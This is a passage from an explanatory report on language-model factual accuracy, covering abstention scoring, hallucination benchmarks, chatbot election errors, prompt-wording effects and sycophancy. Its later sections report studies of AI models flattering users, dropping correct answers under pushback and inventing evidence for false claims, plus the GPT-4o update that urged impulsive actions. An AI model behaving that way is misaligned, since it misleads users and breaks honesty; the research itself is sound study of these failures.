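t = L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, the confidence threshold t for answering is 0.75. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by guessing, so it should abstain. With no penalty for wrong answers, t is 0 and the model should always guess.

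Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can take the stakes into account as a student does in an exam. In February 2026, they tested this on SimpleQA with four models from 2025. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, related to semantic entropy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each arrow in the table runs from the score without this check to the score with it.

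| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

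The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared about that measure would leave it out. When the rule was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty. Part of this improvement came from a change in procedure, because when the rule required models always to guess, the check picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a safer model, but not whether training under those rules would produce one, since the researchers didn't train any models. Stating the rule also wasn't enough to make these models careful. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions even though accuracy tests penalise abstaining, so developers evidently don't aim only for accuracy. Kalai and colleagues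 point out that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

### The current benchmark

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It has three main measures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = % correct − % wrong

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

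The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had both the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. Because this rate is derived from rounded published numbers, the true one could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The lowest published hallucination rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

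Both results can be true because the models respond differently to questions they can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate is measured on only part of the test, so its wrong answers can't be much more than 4% of all questions. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon.

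A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, came third with 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Which behaviour is better depends on how harmful an error is. The net score uses a penalty of 1 per error. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that with an accuracy of only 15%. Claude might abstain more often if the question included such a penalty.

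### Errors in deployed chatbots

People mostly use language models through chatbots, many of which can search the web. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services, using questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

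Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's report on the study (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

Voting rules are hard for language models to get right, for reasons that the theory of one-off facts doesn't cover. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that these rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election. An old deadline may appear on many web pages that were correct when they were written.

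In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models on false claims circulating online. Its staff entered a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing their own article on it, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For instance, answers from Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models identified an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Some answers improved after Full Fact published its article. Grok's new answer retracted a quotation wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but incorrectly stated that he was not the mayor.

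Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar point about the interface, and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Full Fact didn't report how many answers it collected in total, so the 39 errors it found can't be converted into an error rate.

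An older series of tests shows how much refusals affect such figures. According to The Decoder, the company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots refused to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same year, the share of responses repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. If the remaining answers were correct, accuracy rose from 51% to 65%, but the net score (accuracy minus the share of false answers) fell from 33 to 30. The chatbots also gained web search during that year, which exposed them to unreliable sources, so guessing was not the only cause of the increase in false answers.

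Results can also depend on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed.

These figures aren't comparable to the 57% or the 4% from AA-Omniscience, which are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The voting test's 13.9% is a share of answers. The benchmark's nearest equivalent is Claude Fable 5.2's 12% of all questions, but the similarity means little because the tests cover different material. The benchmark uses difficult questions with settled answers, the voting test used questions people type into Google, and Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people. The systems also differ, since a chatbot that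 searches the web can avoid an error its model would make from memory, or copy one from an outdated page.

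## How does the wording of a question change the answer?

If Innovating for the Public Good had phrased its voting questions differently, some of the chatbots' answers would probably have changed. Wording can affect an answer even when it adds no information about the subject and gives no hint of what the user believes. In published tests, accuracy has changed with typing errors, the layout of the prompt, the language of the question, requests to be brief and instructions such as "You are an expert in law". The reported effects range from less than one percentage point to 76, though the way researchers marked the answers accounts for part of the largest effects.

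### Continuing different kinds of text

A language model continues the whole prompt, so the wording of a question affects what kind of text it produces and what kind of writer it imitates. "Which lies further north, Rome or New York?" reads like a line from a geography quiz, where the answer printed next is usually right. "ok so is nyc further up than rome or what" reads like a chat between friends, who may think of New York's cold winters and get the answer wrong.

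Suppose there were only these two kinds of text, and let w be the weight that the model gives to the reference-style kind. Then

P(correct) = w × P(correct | reference) + (1 − w) × P(correct | casual)

Suppose correct answers have a probability of 0.95 in reference-style text and 0.5 in casual text. With the formal wording, the model might give reference-style text a weight of w = 0.9, so it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. If the casual wording lowers w to 0.4, this probability falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68, even though the model has the same information.

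These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't divide prompts neatly into two kinds, but the formula shows when wording should matter. The loss of 0.225 is the change in w (0.5) times the gap between the two kinds of text (0.45). Almost everyone gets the capital of France right, so the gap there is close to zero and wording should make little difference. Post-training also pushes a model to write like a careful assistant however the user writes, which should keep w from changing much. The small networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two versions of Othello do have something like w. Changing one internal signal changed which rules the network applied to the same opening.

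### Format and marking

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts that began with a few solved examples, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples and after training to follow instructions. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. Rewording also had large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

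Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity came from crude marking. In many multiple-choice tests, the software counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without checking what the model would write. A model that is about to write "The answer is Canberra" may give very little probability to a bare "B", so the comparison between letters depends on small differences that a change of format can easily reverse.

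Hua and colleagues tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older marking method. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of four open models was also much more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the software already recognised different ways of writing the same formula, the older method was about as stable as the judge.

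Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, that share was 48%. They present the agreement across templates as evidence of stability, which is fair for average scores because gains and losses cancel out. But when someone asks a single question once, the wording can still determine whether the answer is right.

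Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, tested the effect of politeness by giving GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". On single questions, the share of correct answers differed by as much as 60 points, with "please" doing better on some questions and the order on others. Across the whole set, the differences evened out. With 100 repeats, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of much more than 20 points, so some of these effects are real. But a user has no way to predict which wording will work better on a given question.

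More recently, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 and six open ones. The researchers altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each type of alteration, they took the version that lowered accuracy the most on each test and averaged the drops across the tests. The table gives these averages in percentage points for three of the models.

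| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These are the worst cases, so a typical slip would lower accuracy less. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, by about 2 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so a user who lets it reason for longer might see smaller drops. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which are probably tidier than the ones people would write. Telling Claude to reason step by step made it more accurate overall, but three kinds of damaged wording still lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without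 that instruction.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let p_i be the share of wordings under which the model answers question i correctly, and p̄ the average of these shares. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The last term is the part due to wording. It is zero if the model gets each question always right or always wrong. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly under every wording, one under half the wordings and one under none. The total is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234, and the part due to wording is 0.25/4 ≈ 0.063, or about 27% of the total. The measured share was more than 25% for the two commercial models and around half for most open ones. The team ran each version only once, so these figures include some ordinary randomness.

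### Knowledge, guessing and style

A new instruction can improve a model's score without making its answers more reliable. Imagine 100 factual questions and three instructions, each with a different effect:

| Effect of the instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Draws out more of the model's knowledge | 58 | 22 | 20 |
| Makes the model more willing to guess | 55 | 45 | 0 |
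| Changes only the style | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A model's accuracy rises when it draws on more of its knowledge or guesses more, but guessing also produces more false answers. To tell the two apart, a test has to report wrong answers and refusals separately. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose, but the answers it gave became less reliable. Before the instruction, 43% of those answers were right, and the share fell to about 22% if the model stopped declining to answer altogether. Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt makes the model less willing to guess.

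A change in an answer's style doesn't change its facts, but it can still raise the score if people or language models rate the answers. Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this problem because the model has to pick an option and the score doesn't depend on how well it writes. The format of the reply can still affect the score.

### Asking for a short answer

Companies often tell their chatbots to be brief, which saves money and reading time. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a benchmark from the company Giskard, tested how this instruction affects 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions came from satirical websites such as The Onion and from forum posts, in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. In a sample wrong answer, a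 model answered Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

When told to answer briefly, concisely or in a few words, 11 of 17 language models presented satire as fact significantly more often than under neutral instructions, and resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference. Each model gave about 430 answers under neutral instructions and about 446 under the short-answer instructions. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer had presented the satire as fact.

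Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. A model can answer "Italy" in a few words, but it needs more to explain why no such plan exists. Another possible reason lies in the mixture. Text with one- or two-word answers, such as a quiz sheet, almost always gives an answer and rarely challenges the question, so an instruction to be brief may also make the model more likely to guess. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

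The result also doesn't show that short answers are less accurate in general. Many of the satirical questions contained a mistaken assumption that the answer had to correct, whereas "What is the capital of Australia?" needs only a one-word answer. Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Such a model could reject the assumption in its reasoning and then say so in one sentence, so brevity may well reduce accuracy less in current systems.

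### Assigning an expert role

One of the most popular pieces of prompting advice is to tell the model, "You are an expert in biology." Because the model learned from text by many different writers, this might work by making it continue as a well-informed writer would. But if post-training already makes the model answer as carefully as it can, the sentence adds little.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how giving a model a short expert role affects its performance, using nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks when its role matched the topic fairly closely, such as an expert in ancient history. Gemma-2-27B, given even narrower roles, got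 worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

Irrelevant details, such as telling a model doing algebra that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was green, did more damage. The worst of 18 such details lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in some cases. This figure reflects the worst detail for each task, so it makes models look more fragile than they would with a typical detail. The researchers also used fixed text patterns to extract the answers, so a correct reply in an unexpected form may have counted as wrong, as Hua and colleagues would point out.

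In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that giving a model an expert role made it less accurate on factual questions. They tested six models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long description of the expert. They suggest that the extra instructions interfere with recall, although they did not test this directly. On open-ended tasks, where a language model graded each answer, roles lowered scores for coding, mathematics and the humanities but raised them for writing and for extracting information from a text.

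Some of the improvement was a matter of style. When asked to write an email requesting feedback on a financial report, a model without a role wrote two plain sentences and scored 7 out of 10. Given the role of a writing expert, it added a subject line and a numbered list and scored 9. Scores for science and engineering answers also rose by 0.60, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a more structured format rather than new facts. Giving the model the role of "Safety Monitor" raised its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

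The two teams disagree about whether roles usually hurt, perhaps because they used different models and descriptions. Neither found a dependable gain in factual accuracy. Hu and colleagues report that a 2024 study of 162 roles by Zheng and colleagues didn't find one either. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the wider literature as mixed, with some reports of better reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from open models much weaker than today's best.

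### Asking in another language

Rome's latitude doesn't depend on the language of the question, but a model's training data probably mentions it far more often in English. A question in Dutch makes an answer in Dutch more likely, and the model may retrieve the latitude less reliably when it answers in Dutch.

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six languages. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. Training data seems to explain part of the pattern. LLaMmlein-7B, which was trained on German, scored 46% in German, 43% in English and 36% to 39% in the other four languages. Some multilingual models had gaps too. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 52% in English and 44% in Spanish.

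The models had to choose an option, so a difference in willingness to guess can't explain these gaps. The scoring method might explain some of them, because Mosolova and Seddah compared the probabilities of the options, the method that Hua and colleagues criticised. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by letting four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, answer in their own words. The researchers collected repeated answers to each question, converted them into English and compared how often each answer appeared. The answers still varied systematically with the language.

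An average can also hide how many individual facts a model gets right in one language and wrong in another. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) proposes measuring this as

consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

If a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly in English, and 68 of those 80 correctly in Dutch, its consistency is 85%. Counting how often its answers in the two languages match would also give a model credit for claims it gets wrong in both. The same researchers train probes on the model's activations for each language. If a probe can recover the right verdict on a Dutch claim that the model misjudges, the activations contain the information but the model did not use it.

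Language also affects tasks that depend much less on recall. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic problems and found near-perfect results in every language on simple cases, but gaps between languages on moderately complex ones. The gaps were largest in Tamil and Telugu, and further checks ruled out slight translation errors as the cause. Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, had the smallest gaps on average.

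*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that commercial models were more factual in English than in French or Spanish, and that the gap is narrowing in newer models. The comparison included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But the benchmark used different source material for each language, so the French questions may have been harder.

### Which prompting advice holds up

The evidence supports writing clearly more than it supports using any special phrase. Fixing typos and missing words is worthwhile, because damaged words made every model in *Brittlebench* perform worse. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzed 132,000 prompt variations and found that results changed less with style when prompts used technical terms and explicit instructions. This is a correlation, and a person who uses the right technical term may also be asking a better question. Even so, "What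 is the latitude of Rome in degrees?" leaves less to interpretation than "How far up is Rome?"

Giving the model an expert role is useful for setting the tone or level of an answer, but a reader shouldn't trust the facts more because the answer sounds like an expert's. Politeness made no overall difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. If a question might rest on a rumour or a joke, it is safer to allow an explanation than to demand an answer in a few words. It also makes sense to tell the model that "I don't know" is acceptable, although this may reduce false answers only by making the model answer less often.

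Someone who reads several languages can reasonably ask in the model's strongest language. For the open models in the quiz study, that was often English or French, and the average advantage was about four to six points. Asking again in different words or in another language can also expose an unreliable answer. If one reply puts Rome north of New York and the other puts it south, at least one is wrong. Two matching replies are weaker evidence, because the model may make the same mistake in every wording.

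## What happens when the user is mistaken?

A user who believes that New York is further north than Rome can bring this mistake into a prompt in three ways. The user can state it as a belief: "I think it's New York, but which of the two is further north?" The user can also ask a question that takes it for granted, such as "How many degrees further north is New York than Rome?", which contains a *false presupposition*. Or the user can push back after the model correctly answers "Rome", by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

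Language models often shift their answers towards a user's mistaken belief, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. They also sometimes make the opposite error, answering with what is true when asked only what the user believes.

### Stated beliefs and pushback

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested all three situations on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Accuracy fell by up to 27% even when the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". Llama 2 was the most affected and GPT-4 the least.

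Researchers tested how assistants respond to pushback by challenging answers that were already correct. GPT-4 had said that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user doubted this, it apologised and named India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also tested requests that contained a false assumption, asking for analyses of famous poems but naming the wrong poet. The assistants could identify John Donne as the author of "Song", but often discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her.

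Some movement towards the user is reasonable, because a user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a probability p, and users like this one are right with probability a. If the user disagrees, and the user's errors are independent of the model's, the odds that the model's answer is right become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

With a = 0.6, a model that was 90% sure should still be about 86% sure, while one that was 55% sure should drop to about 45% and switch. So an assistant that gives up an answer it was barely sure of may be behaving sensibly. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants also gave up answers they had just said they were highly confident in, after a challenge that contained no new facts.

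### How training can favour agreement

A preference model is the network that learns human raters' preferences during post-training. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They used these features to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

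A small preference can have a large effect once training optimises for it. One standard method maximises the preference model's score and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the assistant's earlier behaviour. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake, and raters choose the agreeing one with probability p. If the preference model has learned p exactly and training reaches its optimum, then

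new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With p = 0.56, β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the model ends up agreeing about 92% of the time. The same formula works in favour of the truth. If raters choose the correction 56% of the time, the model ends up correcting the user 92% of the time. What matters is which answer wins overall, after raters have weighed agreement against accuracy and everything else.

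Whether a preference model scores a correction above a sycophantic answer depends partly on how good the correction is. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and scored answers to them with the preference model behind Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and others didn't. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must also contribute.

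Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked at the preference data again in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They counted agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In three collections of human choices, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but −2.3 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries. These results weaken the simple explanation that people reward flattery. A model might still learn to agree with the user from data in which the user is mostly right, but the team did not train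 a model on these choices to find out.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a language model as the judge. Claude Opus wrote scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness still penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". For each value, the researchers trained one model with a guide that emphasised it and another with a guide that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was about 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour agreement. Among 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.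 The experiment therefore shows how training can amplify such a bias, but not how large the bias is in commercial systems.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

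The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This fits the account of amplification above, but it is an early assessment in which OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed.

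OpenAI's reviews missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. The trial measured users' approval, which the new reward signal also encouraged, so it was a poor test for sycophancy.

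OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this idea on 14 models, using 3,298 messages from invented users that were written to invite agreement. Without a description of the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Adding a one-paragraph description just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

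### Questions from Chinese web searches

Most of this research uses English. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes-or-no questions taken from real Chinese searches. The models could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The researchers asked each question alone, then with a stated belief such as "I think the answer is No", and finally with the same belief plus an instruction not to go along with the user unless the facts supported it. They compared the replies question by question, with reasoning switched on and off.

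When the user was wrong, DeepSeek without reasoning changed its correct answers most often, switching 12.1% to the user's error and 18.4% to "Uncertain". Models adopted the user's error much more often when they had initially been uncertain. With reasoning, Qwen changed 56.1% of its uncertain answers to the user's error, but it had been uncertain about only 9.5% of the questions, so these changes affected about 5% of all questions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 100 questions, every model changed only 5% to 7% of its correct answers to the user's error.

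Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "Uncertain", but more likely to change an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one. With reasoning, Qwen also switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one more often, while the other two models did so less often.

A reply can also change just because the prompt has an extra sentence. The overall results can be used to check for this, because the researchers also ran every question with a correct belief in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

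| Model | Reasoning | No belief stated | User right | User wrong | User wrong, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 20.6 | 21.2 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen | On | 29.3 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek | Off | 21.0 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek | On | 19.9 | 18.5 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Doubao | Off | 12.5 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 12.3 |
| Doubao | On | 21.1 | 21.8 | 31.1 | 31.5 |

DeepSeek without reasoning had the highest rate of abandoned correct answers, but it was wrong about as often when the user was right as when the user was wrong. The user's stated belief seems to have made its answers less stable without moving them towards that belief. Part of the reason may be a general shift towards "No". Without reasoning, all three models became 4.5 to 9.9 points more accurate when the user wrongly suggested yes to a question whose answer was no. The difference between the "user right"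 and "user wrong" columns is a better measure of the user's influence, and it was larger with reasoning in all three models. For Qwen it grew from 5.6 points to 15.7. Reasoning made the models give a definite answer more often, and those answers often agreed with the user.

The instruction against sycophancy reduced by up to 6.5 points the share of correct answers that models changed to match the user's error. When the user was mistaken, it raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.2 points with reasoning and 2.7 without. DeepSeek's and Doubao's accuracy stayed the same or fell because they changed more of their correct answers to "Uncertain". The instruction also specified when to reply "Uncertain", which may partly explain those changes.

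When the user was right, the instruction lowered accuracy in all six settings, by between 1 and 10 points. For Qwen with reasoning, it raised accuracy by 7.2 points with mistaken users and lowered it by 6.6 with correct ones, so it would lower overall accuracy if users were right more than about 52% of the time. The instruction can still be useful, because someone who asks a model to check a belief wants a second opinion, and a model that mostly repeats the belief doesn't provide one, however often the user is right.

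### False presuppositions

A mistake can be harder to catch when the question takes it for granted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) put the same 25 falsehoods to a small model, Minerva-7B, in five ways. The model answered wrongly 3 times when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise, and 18 times when the question presupposed it. For example, the expected reply to "How many degrees further north is New York than Rome?" is a number, but a model that gives one accepts the false claim that New York is further north.

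In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) varied how strongly a prompt assumed a claim was true. For example, prompts about the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile (it lies to the west) ranged from a neutral request to check the claim to a demand for a report confirming it. The table shows how often three models disagreed with the false claims when reasoning was on.

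| How the prompt treats the claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it is true | 84.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Tentatively believes it | 79.2% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| Takes it as settled and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Requests an article supporting it | 70.3% | 61.4% | 50.2% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

Reasoning helped somewhat. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged only 45.3% of the false claims in the last row. But models can also use reasoning to defend a false claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported a falsehood, and found invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

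Stronger wording also made Gemini 2.5 Pro agree with more of the *true* claims, 91.4% in the last row compared with 80.3% in the first. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of claim fell only from about 82% to 75%. So much of the effect is a general shift towards agreement, and a smaller part is that the model became worse at telling true claims from false ones. The commercial models date from 2025 and the researchers tested them in December 2025 and January 2026, so the newest models may do better.

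Putting a false statement inside a routine task can have an even larger effect than asking a leading question. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then within requests to do a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements when they appeared alone and 10.0% when they appeared within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most robust, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%.

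These task prompts discouraged unsolicited comments, so a model that left the error alone was partly following instructions. Chen and colleagues also wrote up to ten task versions of each statement and report that it typically took one to four tries to get a model to comply. If one failure among several tries counted against a model, the rates overstate how often it would leave the error uncorrected in a single request. Still, a user who asks for a polished paragraph about New York being north of Rome would probably want to know about the mistake before publishing it. The rates don't measure whether the model registers the error internally.

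A model can check every assumption in a question before it answers, but methods that catch more false assumptions also tend to reject more true ones, according to Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They gave Gemini 3 Flash web search and had it check assumptions about facts from Wikidata, an online database. It rejected 93.7% of the false assumptions but accepted 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false assumptions and accepted 31% of the true ones.

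Whether the checker is worth using depends on how common false assumptions are. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13% of a small sample of 100 real chatbot questions. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one assumption, and 130 of those are false. At the Wikidata rates, the checker would correctly reject about 122 of the false assumptions and wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken. When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the 13% figure, simply asking the model the question worked best overall, even though it rarely caught a false assumption. That weighting treats both errors as equally bad. In medicine, accepting a dangerous assumption may be much worse than questioning a sound one, and false assumptions may be more common.

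### When the user asks about their own belief

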